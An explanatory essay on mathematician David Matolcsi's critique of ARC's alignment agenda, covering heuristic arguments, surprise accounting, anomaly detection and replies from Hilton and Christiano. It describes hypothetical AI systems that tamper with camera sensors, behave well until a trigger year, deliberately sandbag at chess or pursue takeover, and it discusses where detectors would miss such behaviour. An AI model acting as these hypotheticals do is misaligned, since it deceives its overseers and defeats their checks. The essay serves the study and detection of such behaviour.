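# David Matolcsi on the Alignment Research Center's theory program

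## ARC's plan and Matolcsi's time there, up to January 2025

David Matolcsi is a mathematician who worked as a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. ARC is a small nonprofit that studies AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Its long-term plan is to have computers find mathematical explanations of what happens inside a neural network, and then to use those explanations to catch models that would turn dangerous. ARC's founder Paul Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu had the fullest picture of this plan. In spring 2025, after leaving, Matolcsi published three posts on the forum LessWrong under the common title *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which explain the plan and his doubts about it. ARC recommended the posts to its own readers. (ARC Evals, the better-known group that tested AI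 models and later became METR, had no part in this work.)

Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%. He says people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%, which would make the work clearly worth doing given the stakes. He admits that his figure may sound overconfident, but says that raising it only out of fear of overconfidence would have "Pascal-mugged" him into working at ARC. The phrase refers to a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines what a person does.

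That is a rule for deciding where to work, not evidence about the plan, because the awkwardness of having to act on a 2% chance doesn't affect whether the chance is 2%. Whatever evidence there is lies in the objections that fill the three posts. The 0% reflects how convincing he finds those objections, without allowing for the possibility that he has missed something.

Matolcsi's account seems to call for some caution, because he says he never fully understood Christiano and Xu's thinking. Shortly after joining ARC, he volunteered to write up its plans for the public, but he kept putting it off because he could never present the plan in a way that sounded right to them. He warns that when he writes that ARC has no solution to a problem, somebody there may have one that he failed to follow. He is fairly sure, though, that he didn't miss a simple and compelling solution in a year of long conversations.

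He is also less pessimistic about ARC than about its plan. He thinks the research has a decent chance of producing some useful technique along the way, as sparse autoencoders (tools that split a network's internal activity into more readable pieces) came out of mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks. He thinks people should judge ARC's results by the ordinary standards of that field and give ARC credit for having a plan at all.

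In the first post Matolcsi wrote that he had become very sceptical by the time he left. He corrected this later in 2025, in a LessWrong note titled *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, where he said he had been very sceptical from the beginning, for largely the same reasons. He stayed at first because he thought that either ARC would convince him or he would show that the plan failed and free his colleagues for other work. After half a year, the arguments were going in circles. The correction matters when weighing his fifteen months at ARC as evidence, because he arrived with his doubts and his time there did not remove them. Christiano, who has since returned to ARC as executive director, agrees with Matolcsi that the agenda is ambitious. In *Returning to ARC* he calls it "an ambitious bet" and says he is excited about its chances.

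### The diamond and the patient schemer

ARC's plan targets two problems. One is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human would be led to believe. The standard example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a machine-learning system predicts extremely well what the cameras will see over the next hour. If it predicts a picture of a diamond, the diamond may stay in the vault, or someone may produce the same picture by tampering with the cameras or leaving a fake.

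Training the system to answer "is the diamond safe?" does not solve this problem, because the people who grade its answers see only the camera footage. An honest answer scores the same as a prediction of what a human would conclude from the footage when the graders judge correctly, and scores worse when tampering has fooled them.

Matolcsi retells the story in his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, with the AI as the vault's guard. One day it steals the diamond and doctors the cameras. This is sensor tampering, which means making the evidence look good instead of achieving a good outcome. Xu gave a grimmer version on the podcast AXRP (2023), in which an AI murders everyone while hacked heartbeat sensors and cameras continue to indicate that people are happy and healthy.

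The other problem is deceptive alignment, also called scheming, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, gave an example in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. His imagined model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so testers who never simulate that year see nothing wrong. Such a model may not need to tamper with the cameras if it does enough harm that nobody gets a chance to correct it afterwards.

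In both cases the overseer can't learn enough from good-looking outputs, so ARC wants to look at how the model produces them. Because ARC also wants a method that keeps working as models grow, it makes worst-case assumptions about how future systems will behave instead of extrapolating from today's. That rules out any scheme that requires a human to understand everything inside the model.

### Looser than a proof

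A neural network is a long calculation whose details depend on numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training, so one could try to prove mathematical statements about it. ARC supported a project by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others that did this for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Hilton drew lessons from the project in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published on 25 June 2024. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the tightest possible bound on the network's accuracy. The shortest shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs of intermediate length exploit the network's structure, and the more structure they exploit, the better the bound for a given length.

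Hilton thinks this approach will not carry over to large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network interact, including interactions incidental to what the network does. Each of these adds an error term, which must be bounded by its worst case. More generally, it is hard to prove that something has no structure. In 2024, Hilton gave examples of facts that seemed too hard to prove, including the even spread of the digits of π and the behaviour of certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so that the output looks random.

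ARC's answer is to assume no structure by default and revise when somebody points some out. This is the presumption of independence, the rule of treating quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. For example, with no known pattern in the decimal digits of π, the best guess is that 1/10 of them are zeros. A heuristic explanation accounts for a network's behaviour using steps like this one. Unlike a correct proof, it can be overturned by later discoveries, but ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the conclusion robust.

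Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. When they find that one curve-detecting neuron feeds into another, they presume without proof that no third neuron cancels the signal, until someone finds one that does. ARC also tried the approach on the transformer from the proof project, approximating the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds had been.

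Matolcsi's example is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. Mathematicians have long found it convincing because of a short heuristic argument. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in ln *n* numbers near a large number *n* is prime. The argument assumes that whether *n* is prime has nothing to do with whether *n* + 2 is. Then both are prime with probability about 1/(ln *n*)², and the expected number of twin pairs up to *N* is about *N*/(ln *N*)², which grows without limit.

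The argument is too crude as it stands, because it predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, since one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The presumption missed this connection. Correcting for it removes the predicted neighbouring pairs and doubles the estimate for twins, because *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd or both even. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower the twin estimate to about 1.32/(ln *n*)², but the conclusion stays the same. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an update by one of ARC's researchers, acknowledges that such simple heuristic arguments are "extremely flawed". The claim is that when one of them fails, there is a better argument that accounts for the failure.

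ARC has turned this into a conjecture, the no-coincidence principle, that every very surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than its statement. Hilton stresses that the explanation can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. The conjecture is related to a question that ARC takes from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians sometimes believe that unproved statements are likely to be true.

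A reversible circuit shuffles the 2^*N* possible strings of *N* bits, and there are (2^*N*)! ways to do this. If a randomly assembled circuit acts like a random shuffle, the chance that it leaves every string unchanged is 1 in (2^*N*)!, which is already 1 in 40,320 for three bits. Anyone who came across a large circuit that left every string unchanged would look for a reason, such as its second half undoing its first. The principle is a bet that such a reason always exists.

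Matolcsi calls the principle the cornerstone of the agenda. He finds it dubious because of some awkward mathematical cases, though he accepts that it is "at least somewhat plausibly true". He is more frightened by the prospect of writing a formal language for heuristic arguments. Mathematicians have used such arguments for a very long time, but nobody has produced a formal language for them like the one that exists for proofs.

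ARC's own publications support his account of the difficulty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* listed properties that a good heuristic estimator should have and looked for an estimator that had them. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates for its terms. In a later update, ARC wrote of that search, "Ultimately, we left the question open." The paper and its follow-up were still the main theoretical focus when ARC advertised for researchers in 2023, shortly before Matolcsi joined. He says that by the time he wrote his posts, ARC had given the general language for mathematics lower priority and was concentrating on the parts closest to neural networks.

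### Surprise, in bits

A machine that searches for explanations needs a score to tell good ones from bad ones. In Hilton's 2024 post, the score is surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation itself (how many things in it just happened to work out) to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once one has the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits. An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit.

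Hilton's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered along the wires. A final gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs is equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so the behaviour has 256 bits of surprise. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each of the 256 results now has only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise.

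The NOT gates have a pattern too. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the leftmost layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, while in every later layer either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so the pattern counts for 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation that starts at −1 and halves at each layer until it reaches −0.125 at the last gate. An OR gate is more likely to output TRUE when its inputs tend to disagree, so the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

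In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating ANDs and ORs, the bottom half is then the exact negation of the top. Either a statement or its negation must be true, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
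|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton knew that the search could stop there because he had built the circuit, by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it. More generally, he suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The best explanation in this example is a proof, but the method doesn't require one. For a circuit that computed a hash function, the best explanation would probably treat the output as random. If a network has merely memorised some facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation as long as nothing else achieves a lower total surprise.

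Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a standard way of choosing the simplest model that fits some data. But using minimum description length on the 256 results would replace the circuit with a simpler one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, while surprise accounting has to explain the original circuit. That is the right task for alignment, because the worry is about the network a company has actually trained.

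The weak point of surprise accounting is how it assigns bits to an observation. Noticing the OR gate counted as only 1 bit because Hilton treated AND and OR as the two possibilities. There are sixteen possible gates with two inputs, and the same observation would have counted as 4 bits if he had started from all of them. ARC calls the set of alternatives the reference class, concedes that its choice here was somewhat arbitrary, and has described choosing one as an unresolved obstacle to making surprise accounting formal. A few bits either way don't matter in a toy circuit, but a trained network has no agreed set of parts to count from, so the choice could determine which of two explanations scores better.

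### The pipeline as Matolcsi left it

As Matolcsi describes the plan, ARC would first design a loss function, a number that measures how bad an explanation is. While a company trains its model, an automated search would look for the explanation with the lowest loss, using a set percentage of the model's training compute. That percentage is the "alignment tax", and ARC hopes it will be small enough for developers to accept. No human would understand the finished explanation, so other programs would have to use it. In mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), they would flag cases where the model's output has a different cause from usual, such as a picture of a diamond that comes from doctored cameras. In low probability estimation (LPE), they would estimate how often the model does something too rare to show up in samples, such as a betrayal that happens only in 2032. Matolcsi says in his third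 post, *Low Probability Estimation*, that he has more hope of useful by-products from MAD than from LPE.

Hilton's 2024 sketch describes how the search could work. It starts with a generic explanation that has many adjustable parameters, perhaps a statistical model of the network's internal activity, and tunes them by gradient descent, the method of small repeated improvements that also trains the network. The circuit suggests that a search like this could easily miss an important first clue, because it follows the steepest improvement. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, and the 84-bit reduction came only with the next discovery.

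The search has to run alongside training because a short explanation may exist and still be impossible to find in the finished weights, a problem the no-coincidence principle does not cover. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could in principle be just as opaque. In its 2026 update, ARC gives this as the reason for recording structure as it forms during training. ARC therefore has to be involved from the start. Matolcsi asks what happens if a lab has stopped training models from scratch and only refines an old one. He understood ARC's position to be that this could be fatal to the plan, and that the lab might have to train a new model.

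Little of this existed when Matolcsi left. ARC's daily work had moved to tiny networks with simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. He used to compare the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic. One team was laying bricks in Liverpool by studying small networks, while another was building the road in New York by working out how to use explanations whose form nobody yet knew. He says his colleagues thought the gap was narrower than he did.

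Matolcsi's shortest account of the program is in a comment under the 2025 note, where he retells three conversations with friends who knew nothing about ARC. He tells one friend that ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare outputs, and the friend asks whether that isn't clearly impossible. Matolcsi answers that ARC only needs to know the probability as well as the model does, but when the friend asks what this means, he has no reply. Another conversation, about MAD, also ends with a question he can't answer. In the third, the friend asks what it means for an argument to have explained a behaviour, and what kind of mathematical object such an argument is. Surprise accounting was ARC's attempt to answer the first of these questions, but Matolcsi doesn't offer it, and he has no answer to the second.

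A colleague from ARC objected that these difficulties are several layers deep, and that you have to work through the details to learn whether they are fatal. Matolcsi replied that outsiders reached them within minutes. He wrote that Christiano and Xu always had answers that sounded convincing at the time, but that he never really understood them and could not reproduce them afterwards. His inability to restate the answers after fifteen months of asking, despite being a trained mathematician, is fair evidence that they were not yet precise, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong. Matolcsi leaves open whether the research direction is fundamentally unsound or he is still missing some of the basics.

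## Which facts about a network need explaining: the first post and its replies

In the first of his three posts, Matolcsi doubts that the explanations ARC wants always exist, and doubts even more that a machine could tell which ones to look for. He puts the first doubt in a footnote, along with his most concrete examples. While he was at ARC, the team tested the no-coincidence principle on famous theorems and conjectures. For all but a few, they could find an explanation that felt about as simple as the statement.

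One was the Basel problem, which asks for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … (the answer is π²/6). Another was Jacobi's four-square theorem, which counts the ways to write a positive whole number as a sum of four squares, treating different orders and signs as separate. The count is eight times the sum of the number's divisors that aren't multiples of 4. For example, the divisors of 2 are 1 and 2, so there are 8 × (1 + 2) = 24 ways to write 2. Both results have proofs, but Matolcsi isn't convinced that either has an explanation as simple as its statement. He admits that this is hard to judge without a formal definition of simplicity, so these two cases are weak evidence.

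The Hadamard conjecture worries him more. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, its size must be a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that one exists for every multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but the team could not find a simple argument for it.

A count like the one for twin primes wrongly predicts that there are no large Hadamard matrices. There are 2^(*n*²) ways to fill a grid of size *n*, and two random rows agree in exactly half their places with probability about √(2/(π*n*)). Treating all the pairs of rows as independent makes the expected number of Hadamard matrices far below 1 already at size 16. But the pairs are not fully independent. When *n* is a multiple of 4 and two rows each agree with a third in exactly half their places, they must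 agree with each other in an even number of places, which roughly doubles their chance of agreeing in exactly half. With that correction, the count predicts matrices up to size 40 and almost certainly none from 44 on.

Yet people keep finding Hadamard matrices. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) lists only 95 sizes up to 10,000 for which nobody knows one, the smallest being 2396. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Anthropic's model Claude, posted matrices for the last twelve missing sizes below 2000, including 668, which had been the smallest open case for about twenty years. The mathematician Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, points out that anyone can check such a matrix with a few lines of code, but that Alpöge did not explain how he found it. Egan and colleagues worked out the structure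 afterwards. In the simplest of the twelve, four blocks make up the whole grid, and each row of a block is the row above shifted by one place, so a search only has to find four rows of signs. This structure helps explain why a matrix exists at a particular size, but not why some such pattern should exist at every multiple of 4. The conjecture was still open in December 2026.

Matolcsi says ARC is "sort of committed" to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found, and he calls this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda. The new matrices make it a little more awkward, because they add evidence that the conjecture is true without explaining why. Still, ARC needs explanations for trained networks, and an unexplainable fact about infinitely many matrices would not show that those networks lack explanations. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence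 principle* also formalises the principle only for a restricted setting. Some cases favour ARC. For example, a heuristic argument explains why primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1, which would otherwise look like an outrageous coincidence.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that explaining something a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. ARC had identified the same risk earlier, in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, where it admitted that it had no simple intuitive story for why the search for specific explanations should be tractable. Matolcsi's main objection is about that search.

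### Barack, Obama and the well-behaved model

If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it continues with "Obama". The pairing has an explanation in the world, including the 2008 election and the events that led to it, but the network doesn't contain that explanation. For anyone studying GPT-2, the pairing is an empirical regularity, a fact the network has learned from data. So ARC can't hope to explain every phenomenon it observes in a network.

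Allowing some facts to go unexplained creates a problem. Suppose a model behaves nicely in tests whenever the prompt asks it to. If that also counts as a brute fact about the training data, the explanation would leave out the motives that a scheming model hides. Matolcsi calls this his biggest fear about finding explanations. He noticed that the team often shelved hard questions until they had solved the problem of empirical regularities, and he came to think the project was most likely to fail on that problem.

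As Matolcsi understood it in 2025, ARC did not plan to draw a sharp line between the two kinds of fact. The loss function would reward the search for explaining the most important things first, before its compute budget ran out. He calls the problem of using this budget well "capacity allocation". The search would need a language in which "Obama follows Barack" is close to an axiom, while "the model is nice when asked" breaks down easily into something like "the model wants power" and "looking nice in tests helps it get power", if that is the model's actual reasoning.

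His example of the difficulty is a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But a search rewarded for finding this connection may use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never knew. This could take arbitrarily more compute than training the model did, and the search may run out before it reaches the deception.

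Restricting the search to the model's thinking would require separating that thinking from the model's knowledge of the world, and Matolcsi doubts that this can be done cleanly. The overseer sometimes needs the world knowledge too, for instance to judge how likely the model thinks it is that a signal to start a coup will appear after deployment. A model's own psychology may also be full of facts that it can't explain, as human psychology is, so the search would have to target whatever the model itself understands. Matolcsi isn't sure that this makes sense, and he can't see how to reach that goal by starting from a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list, where it is meaningless to talk about understanding.

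For much of Matolcsi's last half-year at ARC, the theoretical work got around the problem by assuming a catastrophe detector, a procedure that reliably judges whether an AI's action is catastrophic but is too slow to run on every action. A fast detector would solve the problem by itself, since the operator could block whatever it flagged. The detector might be a weaker, trusted model given a very long time to think about each action of a stronger, untrusted one. ARC could then treat the two models as one and ask why the combination so rarely outputs "catastrophic". Tracing that answer backwards should lead to the parts of the strong model that matter for safety, and the search could ignore the rest.

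Matolcsi complains that nobody had a method for tracing it backwards, so the detector identifies what matters without showing where in the network to look. He also doubts the assumption, because it isn't clear how much smarter a model gets by thinking longer, or whether a trusted model stays trustworthy after a very long debate among copies of itself. In the comments, a reader asked whether having a second network generate the inputs could make the question mathematical. The reply was that this moves the problem to the generator, which somebody has to train on real data and then explain.

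### The replies of 2025

One of the first replies came from a defender of the plan, probably Xu, since Matolcsi thanks "Mark" for it in *David Matolcsi's Shortform*. He pointed out that the same objection seems to apply to ordinary training, where gradient descent has to memorise "Barack Obama" but compress many facts about falling fruit into something like gravity. If the learning problem is set up correctly, reducing the loss is enough to settle these choices. A loss function for explanations would only need to treat as axioms the same facts that training does. Deception would then not pass as an axiom, because a deceptive model behaves well for a reason that is part of the model.

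Matolcsi replied that he was still not convinced. If training roughly amounts to preferring simple models that fit the data, he isn't very surprised that it allocates capacity sensibly, but that preference doesn't rule out scheming. He thinks the search for explanations has a harder job, because it has to explain scheming reliably, even when doing so neither improves the model's performance nor simplifies the account, without wasting effort on everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

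The analogy shows that a loss function can settle such trade-offs without anyone setting a cutoff, but it doesn't provide that loss function. Matolcsi may be overstating how irrelevant scheming is, since a schemer behaves well in training because it is scheming, and a full explanation of that behaviour should mention this. He should worry instead that a simpler explanation, "it behaves well when asked", would score better.

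Hilton thought the best case for ARC's work rests on an intermediate goal rather than on the full alignment plan or lucky by-products. That goal is a formal framework for heuristic arguments that is good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for the same reason that completely reverse-engineering a network would be. Detecting anomalies and estimating rare events would then be proofs of concept, which ARC could revise. He counted "the whole minefield of empirical regularities" among the objections that concerned him most, and largely agreed that explaining everything sounds incredibly daunting.

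Matolcsi answered that the narrower goal doesn't avoid the problem. He strongly suspected that even a method for explaining a varied set of small networks, each doing a simple algorithmic task, would need something like a solution to empirical regularities, and he asked for an example of a useful framework that didn't need one. After talking to others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic alignment application, because any model worth worrying about learns from empirical data. The one exception he could think of was estimating the chance of a mathematically defined catastrophe on mathematically defined inputs, and he didn't find it compelling. He still thought it easier to work out what an explanation is first and deal with regularities afterwards, but agreed to work on both in parallel to some extent. This is the clearest example in the 2025 exchange of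 Matolcsi changing a colleague's mind.

### Explaining everything inside, and learning the rest

In 2026, someone "back at ARC" posted a much longer reply. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, because the comment and *Returning to ARC* both separate learning about the environment from "testing computational machinery". He says ARC now has bolder and more falsifiable answers than when Matolcsi wrote.

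In 2025, he explains, ARC expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. That was scary, because if the queen's value needs no explanation, perhaps the model's honesty doesn't either. ARC has since dropped the idea and now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. If a chess-playing model is 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, ARC should be able to work this out from the model's mechanism, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Empirical regularities arise only where data come from an unknown source, so ARC can't excuse a failure in chess by calling the unexplained fact an empirical regularity.

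The form of the explanation has changed too. In 2025 ARC imagined an estimator G(X|π) that uses an argument π to estimate a quantity X, such as a network's average score. Now it imagines a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where *m* is the amount of computation the estimator may use. For a network with random weights, the estimate should be good even if π is empty. For a trained network, π has to supply the structure that training added. Christiano hopes that a network with a trillion parameters would need a single π of roughly that size, learned during training, which would help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question, one that takes *n* bits to specify, might need another *n* bits of advice.

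This is why he thinks explanations no longer need anything like capacity allocation. π can leave out a network's many unimportant details, because an estimator that needs one can work it out by computing for longer, with a larger *m*. The change also answers another of Matolcsi's objections. Most training compute probably still goes into pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next piece of text, so the search for an explanation has to begin before there is any diamond or vault to explain. Matolcsi found it daunting that an explanation of good text prediction would have to be general enough to later become an explanation of whatever the model does. Christiano accepts that demand. He wants to explain the model itself, with all its learned structure, rather than any particular behaviour, which makes the goal clearer but much more ambitious.

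Capacity allocation returns when ARC has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano says ARC wants roughly the facts that the model has learned, and his method for getting them is close to the 2025 analogy. The model learned about the world by gradient descent on a loss, so if ARC learns everything about the world that it needs to predict that loss, it should learn at least as much as the model did. The idea is more convincing in this smaller role. Apples and the Moon are now part of the data, so nobody has to derive one from the other, and gradient descent is known to predict data well. ARC has still promised to explain everything in the model, including any scheming.

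ARC still has to avoid treating "the model behaves nicely" as a fact about the data. Christiano would do this by preferring simple facts, without drawing a dividing line. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny set of parameters. "Model M always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as M itself, because a theory of the data that mentions M has to contain M. Nature could pick examples at random and throw away any on which M would misbehave, but no sensible learner would adopt that theory. ARC would therefore collect many simple facts about the data and derive M's good behaviour from those facts and M's weights.

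### Tools, delegates and data

Some of what a model achieves depends on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or other people. An explanation that comes from the weights can't contain the internet. While Matolcsi was at ARC, its answer was that the explanation needed only as much knowledge as the model has. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with the aim of explaining the model's real success, as opposed to the model's beliefs about its success. Christiano replies that ARC does want to explain the real success, and that facts about the environment are inputs to the explanation, such as "when I type an expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result". ARC would learn these facts much as machine learning does now, by predicting various quantities and correcting the errors. This reply settles what ARC is trying to explain, though Christiano admits the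 area has had less attention.

Matolcsi has a related worry about explanations that rely on somebody's goals. He expects a shop's shelves to have food because competent people have the job of stocking them, even if he doesn't know how they do it. Explaining events in a world of people and AIs will need steps like this. But "the guard AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an honest guard and of one that has doctored the cameras. The same problem applies to any AI the guard builds and any people it hires. Christiano agrees about the new AI. The guard would be uncertain whether its creation was aligned, and so would we. ARC would offer automated researchers the same alignment techniques it offers human ones, with no guarantee that every later system would be aligned. He doesn't say how much an explanation may rely on the goals of the people, which leaves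 Matolcsi's question about where to stop unanswered.

Learning about the environment from examples seems to clash with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Mike Winer, who wrote the 2026 update for ARC, argues that the exception is necessary because reasoning alone can't reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or for relationship advice. He argues that it is also safe because gradient descent has shaped a model's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, but nothing has shaped the parameters of nature that way. ARC may therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as it understands the model mechanistically.

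In his simplest example, the inputs *x* come from a bell curve with known width and unknown centre, and the task is to estimate the average of some function *f*(*x*) from *T* samples. One method is to apply *f* to each sample and average the results. A second method, which is usually better, is to use the samples only to estimate the centre, then calculate the average of *f* over the whole curve. When *f*(*x*) = *x*² and the centre and standard deviation are both 1, the expected squared error is about 6/*T* for the first method and 4/*T* for the second.

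The second method does better because it uses the fact that the data follow a bell curve. Nobody has such a formula for what people will type into a future chatbot, and Winer says that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about these problems, although he now regards them as bounded technical questions. He also notes that his argument has an exception for data that somebody has poisoned. A more ordinary difficulty is that companies also train models on text that other models wrote, or on a model's own attempts after filtering out the bad ones. Such data do depend on what some model did, which seems to weaken both Winer's argument and Christiano's preference for simple facts.

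Most of the difficulty now lies in π. Winer's best guess is that π would be some kind of compressed description of how the network came about. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, but recreating it that way takes enormous computation, so π might also include longer programs that run faster. This begins to answer what kind of object an explanation is, but Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked. ARC has no non-trivial example of such structure that it fully understands, and he says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

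The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, who tried to make the best case for the approach in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, appears to have raised a separate criticism in a comment under Hilton's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. The commenter calls heuristic arguments a highly useful direction but sees only "somewhat vague associative arguments" for basing an entire alignment plan on them. Christiano's reply doesn't resolve this criticism, because it makes the rest of the plan depend even more on explanations that nobody has yet produced for a large network.

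Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but did not judge the new answers, saying that he no longer followed the work closely enough to engage constructively.

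## Detecting behaviour that has an unusual cause: the second post and what followed

In his second post, Matolcsi asks how ARC, if it had the explanations it is looking for, would use them to catch a dangerous model. One use is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which Christiano described in a November 2022 ARC post. It starts from a trusted dataset of cases in which the cameras show the diamond and the diamond really is in the vault. Such footage is a very specific pattern, with millions of pixels in place and several cameras agreeing from different angles, so there should be an explanation of why the model predicts it. Whenever the model later predicts a picture of the diamond, a program checks whether that explanation still applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the old explanation, that the same object stayed where it was,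 no longer applies, so the program flags the case.

The trusted data may include a few cases of unnoticed tampering, so the program can't accept every cause that occurs there. Christiano proposed choosing a number ε, larger than the share of cases that tampering could account for, and distrusting any cause that the explanation could drop while still covering 1 − ε of the data. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in 95% of the cases, a guard stopped a robber in 4.5%, and tampering went unnoticed in 0.5%. With ε at 1%, the explanation can drop tampering but not the guard. If guards had stopped robbers in only 0.5% of the cases, the explanation could drop them too, and the program would flag a real defence of the diamond as well as tampering.

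ARC hoped this test would help with both of its target problems. For ELK, it would distinguish real diamonds from faked pictures. For deceptive alignment, the ARC post describes a hypothetical model that predicts videos but wants paperclips. In training it predicts accurately to survive, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the videos. Later it gives wrong answers on purpose to help a robot rebellion, and its answers vary with its strategy instead. If a program flags the change, the operator can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano adds that this may be inadequate when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

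### Chess against exhaustive search

Anomalies are hard to define in general, so ARC often worked on an easier case called safe distillation. A trusted model T gives good answers but takes a very long time. A company trains a faster and smarter model U to give the same answers, and worries that U is a schemer. An anomaly here is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give, and the task is to detect it in about the time U takes, without running T. This is a version of the slow catastrophe detector from the first post.

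Matolcsi accepts that this might be possible in principle. U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so the right parts of U should reveal what T would output. He never understood how to use T to find those parts. The vague plan was to look for pieces of U that play the same role as pieces of T.

In Matolcsi's counterexample, T is minimax, which searches every possible continuation of a chess game to the end and takes exponential time, and U is a very good chess program. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's internal activity with steps of the exhaustive search. He finds realistic cases just as hopeless. If U answers in a single pass through its network while T writes out long chains of thought, it isn't clear which parts of U's computation would correspond to which parts of T's. If T can also use a search engine, the explanation of why they agree has to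 rely on empirical regularities again, which the easier case was supposed to avoid.

In August 2026, a reader of *Returning to ARC* asked how an explanation would reveal that a chess program had decided to play badly. Someone, almost certainly Christiano, replied that nobody would ever learn that the program wasn't trying. ARC would instead estimate the program's chance of winning, and the estimate would be lower in games where it wasn't trying. For a takeover attempt, ARC would estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated.

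This avoids Matolcsi's objection, because a chance of winning is well defined even if the program doesn't correspond to minimax. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks this well. Christiano also concedes that the method could miss a takeover that no investigation would uncover. To catch that, ARC would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, which is the problem MAD was meant to solve.

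### Nanobots and new drills

In the general case there is no T to compare with. Matolcsi imagines a trusted dataset in which nobody used nanobots. After release, a robber sends a swarm of them to grab the diamond. The AI guard builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without having left the vault. The question is whether it stayed there for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone can draw a boundary between this defence and sensor tampering.

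His colleagues agreed that MAD would raise false alarms in such cases, but they expected fewer than he did. Matolcsi thinks a somewhat different type of drill might trigger one, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He isn't sure this is a meaningful disagreement, because nobody has anything close to a working algorithm.

Christiano had warned of this problem in the original post, writing that anomaly detection "may work too well". If the trusted data contain no attempted robberies, a clever new defence may look as suspicious as tampering. A reader, Vaniver, commented at the time that important cases typically involve wanting to act for unusual reasons, which is close to Matolcsi's view.

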